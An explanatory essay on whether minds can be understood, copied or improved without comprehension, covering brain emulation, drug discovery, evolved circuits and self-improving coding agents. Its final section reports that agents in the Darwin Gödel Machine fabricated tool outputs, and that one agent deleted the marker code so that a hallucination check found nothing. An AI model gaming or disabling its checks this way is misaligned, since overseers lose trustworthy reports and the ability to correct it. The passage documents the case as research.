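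McGinn's main example is consciousness. In a 1989 paper he claimed that some natural property of the brain accounts for it, and that humans can't form a concept of that property. His argument is roughly that introspection shows us our experiences but not the brain processes behind them. Observation shows us the brain as matter arranged in space, and nothing we observe there explains why a process should feel like pain. Theories based on those observations only give us more concepts of the same kind. McGinn thinks there is a science that would fully explain the link between the brain and consciousness, but that humans can't reach it. This directly challenges Deutsch, because it describes something that humans can't explain but that isn't supernatural.

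Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, object that McGinn conflates two kinds of limit. We might be unable to represent a theory, or we might be able to represent it but not find it intuitive. Seven-dimensional space is an example of the second kind, since mathematicians prove things about it even though nobody can picture it. An explanation of consciousness might be similar, in which case people could write it down, test it and still feel that something was missing.

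Even if McGinn is right about consciousness, his argument doesn't automatically extend to intelligence. The gap he describes is between a physical process and a feeling. Explaining how a network adds 36 and 59 means saying what its parts do and how their effects combine, which experiments are good at revealing. We could therefore know why an AI system gives every one of its answers without knowing whether it feels anything. To argue that intelligence is also closed to us, someone would have to show why experiment and theory can't reach the concepts we need. They wouldn't have to name those concepts, since McGinn doesn't name the property that he thinks explains consciousness.

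### Yudkowsky's reply to Egan

In *Complex Novelty*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) thinks that some insights need a brain of sufficient size and design, and he says Egan seems to believe the opposite. His example is the Rubik's Cube. People who work at it long enough learn general ideas, such as a sequence of moves that swaps a few pieces and leaves the rest alone, or parity, the idea that some quantity is always even or always odd. Yudkowsky would bet that nobody could train a chimpanzee to solve the cube, let alone understand parity.

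As a boy he spent months on a cube that couldn't be solved because someone had taken it apart and reassembled it wrongly. Turning a face never changes the parity of the number of flipped edge pieces, meaning whether it is odd or even. A solved cube has none, so a cube with exactly one flipped edge can't be solved. Someone without the concept of parity could keep turning the faces forever and would think each failure was bad luck.

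The example also supports Egan's view, because people do learn parity. Yudkowsky himself says that some insights require earlier ones, and that it's easier to invent group theory after solving the cube. He doesn't think there is a greatest possible mind, but he calls that a deep topic and leaves the argument for another time, so *Complex Novelty* mostly states the disagreement rather than settling it.

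Humans can understand things that chimpanzees can't, so there has been at least one big step in understanding. Yudkowsky expects more steps above us, while Egan and Aaronson think that was the last one that matters. A common argument for further steps is that it would be an odd coincidence if the highest level of intelligence were exactly the level at which apes could start farming. A good reply from Egan's side is that if there is just one threshold, the first species to cross it will be the first to build a civilisation and ask this question, so we should expect to find ourselves just above it. Both views fit what we know about chimpanzees and humans. Studying minds more capable than ours would be a better test, and there is already some evidence that people can learn new concepts from AI systems that outperform them.

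### Differences between people

Patel used an example among humans to challenge the theory of universal explainers. He told Deutsch that 21 to 24 per cent of Americans score at the lowest level of a national literacy survey and can't do tasks like adding up a bank deposit slip. If they could never explain quantum computing, he asked, wouldn't that refute the theory?

Deutsch accepted that brain damage can put some tasks out of reach, but said that a group this large couldn't all have defective hardware, so the difference must be in their software, meaning what they know, how they think and what they want. He mentioned that Brett Hall says he would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work of learning it. Some of Deutsch's own relatives, who had to migrate to a very alien place, quickly learned languages they had never expected to speak. He said that someone from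 a culture without much formal logic could learn quantum computing, but would have to learn a good deal of formal logic first.

Patel replied with studies of identical twins who grew up in different families. He said that their IQ scores correlate at about 0.8, roughly what we'd expect from one person taking the test on two different days. Deutsch answered that correlations are everywhere and that neither a hardware theory nor a software theory explains this one. He said the cause might be how well adults treat a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half, in response to some aspect of appearance that twins share. Patel objected that parents would have to react reliably to a trait that researchers had failed to identify.

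Deutsch's suggestion does badly by his own standard, that good explanations are hard to vary, because a different age or trait would have served just as well. But the twin studies don't refute his main claim. Genes could affect how quickly people learn without affecting what they could learn eventually, just as the Amiga is slower than the iMac but can run the same programs.

The main weakness is that Deutsch sets no time limit. If somebody fails to understand quantum computing after ten years, he can say that they needed longer or didn't want it enough, so hardly any failure could count against his view. A person who would need 300 years to understand something will die without understanding it, even if nothing about their brain made it impossible.

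## Copying a mind from a blueprint without understanding it

People who would never live long enough to understand a mind might still be able to make one. Parents do this without knowing how a brain works, because their cells follow instructions that nobody has to read. The self-understanding limit is about explaining a mind, which copying doesn't require. Someone copying a mind needs a blueprint, a description complete enough that following it produces a working copy. They can follow it one line at a time, so a longer blueprint takes more time but is no harder to follow.

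### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine could build a complete copy of itself. This posed a problem much like Hayek's regress, because the machine needs a description of itself, and that description is one of its parts.

Von Neumann got around this by using the description twice. He imagined a machine surrounded by spare parts, with its instructions on a tape. The machine has three components:

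- A constructor reads a tape and builds whatever the tape describes.
- A copier duplicates any tape symbol by symbol, without acting on what the symbols mean.
- A controller runs the constructor, then runs the copier, and puts the new tape into the new machine.

The three components together are D, and the tape that describes them is φ(D). The constructor uses φ(D) to build a second D, and the copier makes a second φ(D). The copier works the same way whatever the tape describes. The result is two complete machines, each made up of D + φ(D). The tape describes D but not itself, so the regress doesn't start.

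A sentence can work the same way, as in *Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"*. Anyone who follows this instruction reproduces it, whether or not they notice. Cells also use their DNA twice, reading genes to make proteins and copying the whole strand when they divide. Von Neumann described this arrangement before Watson and Crick published the structure of DNA in 1953.

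The constructor can be much simpler than the thing it builds, because the extra complexity comes from the tape. The constructor is therefore another exception to Lichtman's limit on what machines can produce.

Copying an AI system is easier still, because its blueprint already exists as a file of weights. At two bytes per weight, a model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes. A drive that writes one gigabyte a second can copy it in 200 seconds. The copying program treats the weights like any other file and can check the copy bit by bit, so neither step requires understanding the model. The file does nothing until someone loads it into the short program that defines the network. That program corresponds to von Neumann's constructor.

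### Scanning, translating and running a brain

Anyone who wants to copy a brain has to get the blueprint from its tissue. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) gives a roadmap for copying a brain in three steps. The first is to scan a preserved brain in enough detail to see its smallest relevant parts. Software then turns the images into a model by tracing the cells, as Lichtman's does, finding the synapses (the junctions where one cell influences another), and estimating numbers such as the strength of each connection. Finally, a computer runs the model, updating every simulated cell from moment to moment and connecting the brain to a simulated body and surroundings.

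Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation from a simulation, which only has to match the original's outward behaviour. Suppose a system has state x(t) at time t, receives input I and gives output O(t):

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)).

A model simulates a system if it gives nearly the same outputs for the same inputs. It emulates the system if it also has the same update rule, apart from a relabelling of the states. A printed table of the Sinclair calculator's answers would be a simulation, while Shirriff's program is an emulation because it runs the calculator's own code. This definition of emulation is too strict for a brain, since tiny differences can grow until the model and the original do different things. Sandberg and Bostrom would accept a model whose errors are smaller than the brain's own random noise.

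The distinction between imitating a person and emulating their brain matters most in situations that nobody has tested. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably invent one. A diary contains far too little information to reconstruct the writer's brain. A true emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

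To write the rule f, the builders need to know how neurons and synapses respond to signals, but not how thought arises from those responses. Sandberg and Bostrom give the example of brain rhythms, which some neuroscientists think help to bind features into a single concept. If the model's neurons behave correctly, the rhythms will appear whether or not the builders know what they are for. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that the builders need some knowledge of how the whole brain works to decide which data to collect and to recognise whether the result is behaving properly.

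How much the builders need to understand depends on how detailed the model is. A model made of whole brain regions would run on a modest computer, but its builders would have to know what each region computes. A model made of molecules requires little knowledge beyond existing physics and chemistry, but takes an enormous amount of computing. Builders can therefore replace some understanding with computing power. Most participants in the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap favoured levels of detail in between, from networks of firing neurons down to models that include some of the chemistry inside each cell.

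The plan assumes that details stop mattering below some level. Computers have such a level, since a program runs the same way despite small changes in the currents inside the chip. Turbulent water doesn't, because small eddies keep affecting large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom say that if brains have no such level between atoms and visible behaviour, whole brain emulation is infeasible. Saxe's worry that nobody knows which details are important therefore applies to copying as well as explaining, though it is less damaging to copying. Someone building an emulation who is unsure about a detail can include it if the computer has room, whereas an interpreter who includes it has one more thing to understand.

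### The worm

Biologists published the wiring of the 302 neurons of *C. elegans* in 1986, after 15 years of work. Gerry Rubin, then a graduate student at the same laboratory, recalled in International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* that the team soon found its computer was too weak for the job. They instead traced the neurons by hand on photographic prints with coloured markers. The diagram shows about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, where electric current passes directly between cells.

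Forty years later, there is still no complete working copy of the worm, and the State of Brain Emulation Report (2025) acknowledges that sceptics often bring this up. But the 1986 wiring diagram wasn't a blueprint, because it left out the cells' electrical activity and combined parts of several worms. As many as 40 to 50 per cent of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex.

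Some signals don't follow the wiring. Worm neurons release neuropeptides, small molecules that can affect cells the releasing neuron has no synapse with. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of cells. The signals often didn't go where one would predict from the wiring, and no model of the worm yet includes neuropeptides.

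OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, produced a simulated worm that can crawl. Its neurons drive its muscles, but in the published version the body sent nothing back to the neurons. The project had to estimate many properties of the worm's cells from measurements on other species. The simulated worm doesn't follow chemicals, seek a preferred temperature or learn as real worms do.

BAAIWorm, published in 2024, connects a simulated worm's senses, neurons and body in a loop, and the worm zigzags towards a chemical that attracts it. The model includes 136 of a real worm's neurons. Its builders checked five of them against electrical recordings and based the rest on cells with similar functions. A computer then adjusted the synapses until activity across the network resembled recordings from real worms. This shows that a network with roughly the worm's wiring can produce the behaviour,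 but the settings in a real worm may be quite different. BAAIWorm was also built for this one behaviour, so it is little help in understanding how a worm learns or sleeps.

A third group trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms without using the wiring. Their best networks could predict neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. Zanichelli and colleagues report that predicting about two minutes ahead would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. The networks have no body or senses. They are simulations rather than emulations because they learn patterns in the activity without reproducing what causes it.

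### The fly

The fruit fly has more than 400 times as many neurons as the worm, yet its wiring diagram has led to more impressive predictions. In 2024, researchers published a complete map of a female fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. The same year, Philip Shiu and colleagues turned most of it into a working model. Each model neuron adds up its incoming signals, which slowly leak away, and fires when the total passes a threshold. Digitaltoo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026) explains that an AI system inferred whether each connection excites or inhibits the next cell.

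When Shiu's team activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the activity spread to neurons that real flies need to start feeding, according to a passage from the paper quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*. The team didn't have to work out beforehand how a fly decides to eat. This is probably the best evidence for copying from a blueprint, since a wiring diagram and a very crude rule for neurons were enough to get some real biology right. But the model leaves out neuropeptides and hormones, and it can't learn.

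In March 2026 the company Eon Systems, where Shiu is a senior scientist, connected this brain model to a simulated fly body with 87 joints. The virtual fly walks, grooms itself and feeds. Every 15 milliseconds, the program turns events such as touching food into signals to particular sensory neurons, lets the activity spread through the brain model, and reads off the results. But people designed much of the connection between brain and body. Digitaltoo reports that a few neurons control everything the body does, including two for turning and one for forward speed. A separate model handles vision. The 2024 map also leaves out the nerve cord, which contains the circuits that move a real fly's legs. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that Eon had published code for the brain model but not for its link to the body, which was the new part.

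A map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, including the nerve cord, prompted a wave of online demonstrations in September 2026 in which virtual flies seemed to play the video games Doom and Beat Saber. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the code he could find and concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly. Most of the demonstrations lacked a full loop from sensing to moving. The creator of the Beat Saber fly said that it was overtrained on a single track and couldn't play others, and it made little use of what it saw. If good play comes mostly from the added training, it is very weak evidence that the brain is a faithful copy.

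### Mice and people

Eon hopes to emulate a mouse within two years, but mapping a mouse's 70 million neurons would be an enormous job. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust estimated that imaging the brain would cost $200–300 million and that checking the traced neurons by hand would cost another $7–21 billion, according to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*. AI has since made the checking much cheaper. The Allen Institute's *how far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that emulating a human brain is a few decades away.

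Finding out how all those neurons behave may be harder than mapping them. Researchers can take their time photographing a dead brain, but they have to record activity while the animal is alive. Nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of the individual neurons in any animal's brain at once, and the largest recordings in mice cover about 1 per cent. Researchers trying to emulate a brain will therefore have to infer most cells' behaviour from their shape and chemistry. Zanichelli and colleagues call this an unsolved problem and recommend working on it in worms, flies and young zebrafish, in which researchers can measure both wiring and activity. Copying a brain doesn't require a theory of thought, but it does require much better knowledge of neurons than anyone has now.

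### A perfect copy of a microprocessor

Suppose that all these problems were solved and scientists had a perfect copy of a brain. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested how far standard methods would then get them. They chose the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip with a design that engineers understand completely. Other researchers had photographed the chip, traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors and built a simulator accurate enough to run video games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours" and studied it as neuroscientists study brains.

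They began by damaging one transistor at a time and checking whether each game would still start. Damaging any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while damaging any one of 186 others stopped only one game. A transistor that only Donkey Kong needs is not specific to that game, because transistors carry out simple steps in operations such as addition. Researchers can therefore learn little about what transistors do from which ones a game needs to start.

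Next, they treated each transistor's switch from off to on as a neuron firing. A few transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the latest dot on the screen, but none of those they examined had a direct role in setting it. Average activity in different areas of the chip showed rhythms like brain waves, but these were just by-products of the computation.

Other methods did better. Granger causality, which tests whether past activity in one area improves predictions of later activity in another, correctly showed that the chip's registers, which hold numbers, influence its accumulator, which holds the results of calculations. But it missed some of the influence in the opposite direction. Another method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns. Some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory, which are real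 features of the chip but don't explain how it runs a program.

Jonas and Kording concluded that current methods may fail to explain the brain however much data researchers collect. They recommended testing new methods first on chips, where anyone can check the answer. *A dynamical perspective* later drew the same lesson for the study of how cells control their genes, where huge datasets have also produced few satisfying explanations.

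An obvious objection is that neurons are noisier than transistors and come in hundreds of types, and that brain areas may be more specialised than parts of a chip. Jonas and Kording accept these differences but argue that most of them should make the chip easier to understand than a brain. A better objection is that starting a video game is a poor experiment, because it uses many parts of the chip at once. Jonas and Kording largely agree. They say they would have learned more from damaging transistors if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, and that it would have helped to know in advance that processors contain circuits for adding.

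Shirriff's work on the Sinclair calculator supports this last point. He also started from photographs of a chip, but he knew what a calculator's program has to do and could look for the parts that did it. So the microprocessor study shows that a perfect copy and unlimited data aren't enough without good ideas about what to look for, not that chips or brains are beyond human understanding.

### What a copy is good for

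A copy does make experiments much easier. Jonas and Kording could damage each transistor in turn, starting from an undamaged chip each time, which no one can do with a living brain. With a copied mind, a researcher could save its state, ask it a question, restore the state, change one connection and ask again. Any difference in the answer would come from that change, as long as the program used the same random numbers both times. In a similar experiment, BAAIWorm's builders removed the connections between its neurons and found that it had trouble moving forward.

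A copy could also help doctors, who might try a treatment on an emulation before giving it to the patient. Humphries argues in The Transmitter that repairing brains may be a more reasonable goal for neuroscience than completely understanding them, and that good predictions could be enough to repair them. But a copy only predicts the effect of a given change, so its owner would still need a theory or a lot of trial and error to find which change to try. And even if a copied mind behaves well in a million tests, its owner may not know why, or whether it would behave well in a new kind of situation.

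Lichtman told Nautilus that we wouldn't understand a network wired like a human brain any better than we understand deep learning. That's probably true when someone first switches it on, but it would still be much easier to study than a living brain. A saved copy would also avoid the problem of a mind that grows as it tries to explain itself. An emulated scientist could study an earlier copy of herself, which would stay the same size however many notes and computers she added.

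## Improving a mind without understanding it: drugs, evolution and training

Improving a system requires a source of changes and a test that shows which results are better. It doesn't require a theory of how the system works, because changes can be kept or discarded based on the test results alone. If this argument holds for minds, people could build minds far more capable than their own even if the self-understanding limit is true.

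The procedure is a short loop:

1. Score the system on the test.
2. Make a copy with one change, and score the copy.
3. If the copy scores higher, keep it and discard the original. Otherwise discard the copy.
4. Go back to step 2.

Suppose a machine has 20 switches, each with one right setting, and its score is the number of switches set correctly. An engineer can see the score but has no idea what any switch does. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, so working through them in order would take about 524,000 attempts on average. With the loop, she flips one random switch at a time. If ten are right at the start, half of the possible flips help, and the first gain takes two trials on average. When 19 are right, only one flip in 20 helps, so the last gain takes 20 trials. The average total is

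20/10 + 20/9 + … + 20/1 ≈ 59 trials.

The loop is this fast only because the score rises with partial success. If the score stayed at 0 until every switch was right, the engineer would be back to searching blindly. She would also get stuck if two switches helped only when she flipped them together. Speed also depends on how long each trial takes. At one second each, 59 trials take about a minute, but if each were a six-week test on patients, they would take almost seven years.

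### Drugs found by their effects

Psychiatrists found their first modern drugs largely by noticing what worked. In the late 1940s the Australian psychiatrist John Cade suspected that a toxic substance in the body caused mania. He tested uric acid on guinea pigs, using its lithium salt because it dissolves easily, and the animals became placid. Lithium without the uric acid had the same effect, so he gave it to ten manic patients, and they improved. Cade's theory of mania was wrong, and the guinea pigs may have been ill from the lithium, but doctors still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder.

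Chlorpromazine, the first antipsychotic, came out of French research on antihistamines. Henri Laborit, a naval surgeon, wanted a drug to protect patients from surgical shock, and he noticed that this one left them calm and indifferent. The psychiatrists Jean Delay and Pierre Deniker gave it to psychotic patients in Paris in 1952. Researchers found evidence only about a decade later that it works by blocking the brain chemical dopamine.

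The first antidepressants had similar origins. Iproniazid was a tuberculosis drug that made some patients unusually cheerful. The Swiss psychiatrist Roland Kuhn tried imipramine on people with schizophrenia because its structure resembles chlorpromazine's. Imipramine did little for them but helped patients with depression. These doctors all had reasons for their choices, but their theories were wrong or concerned some other illness. They succeeded because they watched their patients closely enough to notice an effect they hadn't predicted.

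In *How were new medicines discovered?* (2011), David Swinney and Jason Anthony counted 259 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved between 1999 and 2008. Of these, 75 were the first to work in a new way, and 50 of the 75 were small molecules, the kind of drug that usually comes as a pill. Researchers had found 28 of the 50 by phenotypic screening, which means trying compounds on cells or animals and looking for a useful effect. They had found 17 by starting from a target, a molecule in the body that they thought was involved in the disease. This was surprising because most of the industry had by then focused on targets.

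A later count found the opposite. *The discovery of first-in-class drugs* (2014) attributes 78 of 113 drugs approved from 1999 to 2013 to target-based methods. It argues that the earlier count came too soon to show what targets could do, because drugs take so long to develop. The later count also includes biologics such as antibodies, which the earlier figures of 28 and 17 leave out. Companies usually design biologics for a known target. Counting all 25 of Swinney and Anthony's new biologics as target-based would raise the 17 to 42 of 75 drugs, a majority.

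Trial and error has produced many important drugs. Some knowledge of the body helps, but not much is needed. A chemist who designs a drug to block one receptor doesn't have to know how a brain produces moods, and still needs a trial to find out whether patients get better.

These drugs all treat illness. The results for healthy people who want to think better are much weaker. In 2020 Carl Roberts and colleagues pooled placebo-controlled trials in healthy adults and found that methylphenidate (Ritalin) improved performance on cognitive tests by about 0.21 standard deviations overall, and modafinil, a drug for staying awake, by about 0.12. They found no reliable overall benefit from d-amphetamine. An improvement of 0.21 would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. The largest gain they reported, 0.43 for recall on methylphenidate, would move the same person to about the 67th,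 but only on recall tasks and while the drug lasts.

### Intellectual debt

The makers of Provigil, a brand of modafinil, admit in its leaflet that they don't know how it keeps people awake. The Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain calls this "intellectual debt", because people use an answer now and leave the explanation for later. His main example is aspirin, which chemists made in 1897. Zittrain says nobody explained how it worked until 1995, but John Vane showed in 1971 that it stops the body making prostaglandins, which cause pain and swelling. Even by the earlier date, people had taken aspirin for more than 70 years without knowing why it worked.

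Zittrain doesn't think such debt is always bad, and he says only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because its mechanism was unknown. But he worries that machine learning extends the methods of drug discovery to nearly every subject. He gives the example of a Google image recogniser that was very good at identifying cats. Students at MIT changed the pixels of a cat photograph too slightly for people to notice, and the system labelled it guacamole with complete confidence. Nobody could have predicted this error from the system's record on ordinary photographs.

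Debts can also interact. In 2011 two Amazon sellers were using simple pricing programs for the same used biology textbook. One set its price at 99.83 per cent of its rival's, and the other at 127.059 per cent of the first one's. Each round therefore multiplied the price by

0.9983 × 1.27059 ≈ 1.268.

At that rate, a $50 book takes 44 rounds to pass $1.7 million, the lower of the two prices a biologist saw. Each rule made sense on its own, and anyone could have understood both, but nobody checked how they would work together. When nobody understands the systems even separately, the only way to find such problems in advance is to test combinations, and a thousand drugs make 499,500 pairs.

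Zittrain proposes keeping track of where people rely on unexplained answers, so that researchers can work on the riskiest cases first. This seems sensible, but it assumes that researchers can find the explanations. If a mind were beyond human understanding, its users would always be relying on answers that nobody could explain.

### Competence without comprehension

Evolution has run the loop for billions of years, with mutation supplying the changes and survival testing them. In 1868 Robert MacKenzie, a critic of Darwin, called the theory absurd because it implied that to make a perfect machine "it is not requisite to know how to make it". The philosopher Daniel Dennett liked to quote the passage because he thought MacKenzie had described the theory correctly and that the theory was true.

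Dennett called the result "competence without comprehension". A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest, which gets it more food. The chick doesn't know this is the reason for its behaviour, and nothing else did until biologists worked it out. Dennett thought human comprehension was built from parts that don't comprehend anything. If he is right, evolution has already produced minds that understand things without understanding anything itself.

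Engineers can run the same process on a machine. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used a chip made of cells whose functions and connections software can reset. He wanted a circuit that would distinguish a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone by giving 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This is easy with a clock, but he didn't provide one, and many people told him it couldn't be done. A signal crosses a cell in a few billionths of a second, while the tones' cycles last around 100,000 times longer.

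Thompson described each circuit by a string of 1,800 bits, which configured a 10 × 10 corner of the chip. He began with 50 random strings. The computer loaded each one onto the real chip, played it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored it by the difference between its average outputs for the two tones. The best string went into the next generation unchanged. The computer made the other 49 from parents it picked with a preference for high scores. It often joined part of one parent to part of another, and it flipped an average of about 2.7 bits per string.

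The best of the original 50 circuits produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best circuit mostly copied its input to its output. By generation 2,800 it could distinguish the tones, except for some rapid glitches, and by about 4,100 its output looked perfect on the oscilloscope. At five seconds per circuit, 5,000 generations of 50 circuits take about 14 and a half days, and the whole experiment took two to three weeks. Thompson was busy with another project at the time, so he reckoned that it had taken no human time.

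He then tried to find out how the circuit worked. He held cells at a constant value, one after another, and checked whether performance suffered, much as Jonas and Kording damaged transistors. Only 32 of the 100 cells mattered. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit got worse when he held them constant, in one case much worse. He suggested that they might be influencing their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling, but he didn't know. The circuit was using its logic gates as analogue components, which digital designers deliberately avoid.

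The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg argued that it's usually easier to make a circuit that does something than to explain how an existing circuit does it, a rule he called "downhill synthesis and uphill analysis". The roboticist Hans Moravec based a forecast on the same idea in *Ripples and Puddles*, an essay for Edge from around 2000. He doubted that engineers would reach humanlike intelligence by working out its principles, or that simulating nervous systems would get there first. He wrote that "when insight fails, Darwinian trial and error will suffice", and expected companies to improve robots step by step, with the market as the test.

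Moravec's evidence was that evolution had already done it. The largest nervous systems had doubled in mass about every 15 million years since the Cambrian explosion, half a billion years ago. That is 33 doublings, enough for a nervous system of half a microgram to grow to about 4 kilograms. He expected machines to follow the same path much faster, and the Edge essay describes robots with the abilities of lizards, then mammals, then small primates, then people. Progress didn't follow that order, since language models learned to write essays and programs before anyone could buy a robot that reliably tidied a kitchen. But they learned through a great deal of automatic adjustment and testing, so Moravec was more right about the method than about the order.

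### Training as a search

Training a network is a similar kind of search with a much better source of changes. Instead of altering weights at random, the computer calculates which way to move each one. If w is a weight, L the error and η a small step size, the rule is

new w = w − η × (the rate at which L rises as w rises).

For example, a network might have a single weight, w = 2, that multiplies its input. For an input of 3 the right answer is 9, but the network gives 6, so the squared error is 3² = 9. The error changes with the weight at a rate of 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18, so raising the weight slightly reduces the error. With a learning rate of η = 0.01, the new weight is 2.18, the output is 6.54, and the squared error falls to about 6.05. Repeating the step brings the weight close to 3.

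This method, gradient descent, avoids testing each weight separately. Finding the slopes for 100 billion weights by nudging them one at a time would take 100 billion runs of the network for a single step. Working backwards from the error gives all the slopes with roughly as much computation as three runs. Gradient descent calculates one change instead of choosing between rival copies, as evolution does, but it needs no more insight into the task. The same rule trains a network to recognise cats or to add numbers. Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that general methods with a lot of computing tend to beat methods built on human insight, is partly about how well gradient descent works.

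People still have to choose the examples, the measure of error and the overall design of the network. Engineers often choose the design by trial and error too, and researchers are now trying to have AI systems choose it.

### The Gödel machine and the Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only when it can justify the change. It searches for proofs about its own code and, as *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes it, makes a change once it has proved that the change will increase its expected utility, a measure of how well it is likely to achieve its goals. Because the proof replaces a test, the machine never has to try a bad change to find out that it is bad. This is about the most demanding form of improvement through understanding, because the machine has to show from a description of itself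 why a change will help.

Nobody has built a practical Gödel machine, a program that changes its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, say that such proofs are impossible in practice without restrictive assumptions. For example, a tool for running tests sounds useful to any system that writes code, but it may confuse a system whose model or task doesn't suit it. Instead of requiring a proof, they score each modified version of their system on coding benchmarks.

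The system begins with one coding agent, a program that lets a language model edit files and run commands. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, and that agent rewrites its own code to produce a child. The system tests the child on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. Since modifying an agent is a programming job, an agent that is better at programming should also be better at improving itself.

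The system favours agents that score well and have few children. An agent that solves a fraction α of the problems and has n working children gets the weight

1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n).

An agent that scores 50 per cent and has four children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. One that scores 40 per cent and has no children gets about 0.27, so the system is 2.7 times as likely to pick the weaker agent. Picking weaker agents helps with the problem of the two switches that have to move together, because an agent that is worse than its parent can still have a descendant that is better than either of them.

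After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the problems on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults, compared with 20 per cent for the original agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The best SWE-bench result was 39 per cent when the original agent made all the changes, and 23 per cent when the system kept only the latest agent instead of an archive. Programmers would recognise most of the improvements, such as replacing a single passage instead of overwriting the whole file, or making several attempts and picking the best.

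A SWE-bench run of the Darwin Gödel Machine took two weeks and cost about $22,000, and only about half of the new agents could still edit code. That's expensive for 80 trials, but 80 is far fewer than the 250,000 Thompson needed. The Darwin Gödel Machine needed so few partly because a second language model read the records of a failed attempt and suggested one improvement for the agent to make. Every trial therefore used some understanding of programming, though it came from a language model rather than a person. Better guesses reduce the number of trials needed, which is why knowing a drug target can help even when nobody understands the disease.

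The Darwin Gödel Machine improved the tools and instructions around the language model but left the model unchanged, which is more like giving a person a better workshop than a better brain. The improvements also helped when the agent ran on other models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19 per cent of the SWE-bench problems and the evolved one solved 59.5 per cent.

Later systems have changed how the loop selects agents and what it can rewrite. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by how all its descendants perform, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a problem. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let each agent also rewrite its procedure for making improvements, which was fixed in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

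They tried this outside programming. In one task an agent had to predict whether a conference had accepted or rejected a research paper, and its score on new papers rose from 0 to 71 per cent. The zero is misleading because the first agent gave its answers in the wrong format. An existing reviewing agent made by people scored 63 per cent. In another task the agents wrote the reward rules for training a simulated four-legged robot. They practised by writing rules for walking, then had to write rules that would get the robot's body as high as possible. Most of the final agents got it to jump, while a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to the task often got it only to stand tall.

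Agents that had learned to improve themselves on these two tasks were also better at producing agents that grade mathematics, a subject new to them. Almost all of the benefit came from the part that makes improvements. This is some evidence that a system can improve its own ability to improve. But Zhang and colleagues note that the language models were again frozen and the tasks fixed. They don't claim to have shown improvement that accelerates or continues without limit.

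### What the test leaves out

Selection improves whatever the test measures, which may not be what the tester wanted. Zhang and colleagues saw this when they tried to fix a fault in the agents produced by their Darwin Gödel Machine. The language model sometimes claimed to have run a program and made up the output. They had the software add special markers to the record whenever an agent really used a tool, so markers in the model's own text showed that it had made up the tool use. One agent got a perfect score by deleting the code that added the markers. The check then found nothing, but the model could still make up outputs. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking program from the agents, and they report that this kind of cheating was more common when they didn't.

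They caught it by reading the changes to the code, which were short and in ordinary Python. If the agent had made the same change in billions of weights, they would not have found it by reading the weights. So the loop can run without understanding, but people may need some understanding to check that it has produced what they wanted.

Writing a good test can take understanding as well. In an early attempt, Thompson scored circuits only by whether their output was above or below the level that counts as "on", and evolution got nowhere, just as the engineer does when the machine scores 0 until every switch is right. Later he had to correct the formula to give zero to a circuit that copied its input, because the population otherwise got stuck on such circuits. Evolution had also tested circuits on only one part of the chip, and the finished circuit did less well when he moved it to another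 part.

Harm may also appear after the test is over. Cade's first lithium patient died of lithium poisoning in 1950, because the dose that helps is not far below the dose that kills. Iproniazid was withdrawn from most countries in the early 1960s after it damaged patients' livers. Chlorpromazine can cause involuntary movements that begin after months or years of treatment and sometimes never stop, so a six-week trial can't detect them. An AI system that has passed all its tests could also cause harm later.

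When the thing being tested is a computer file, little is lost if it fails. Thompson discarded almost all of his 250,000 circuits, which no one could do with patients. In Noema's *AI May Be Smarter Than We Think*, the philosopher Jacob Browning says that one advantage of having a mind is that simulations let a learner avoid fatal trials. But a simulation includes only the dangers its makers thought of. A capable AI can also do damage during a trial, which is why Zhang and colleagues ran their agents in a sealed-off environment with time limits.

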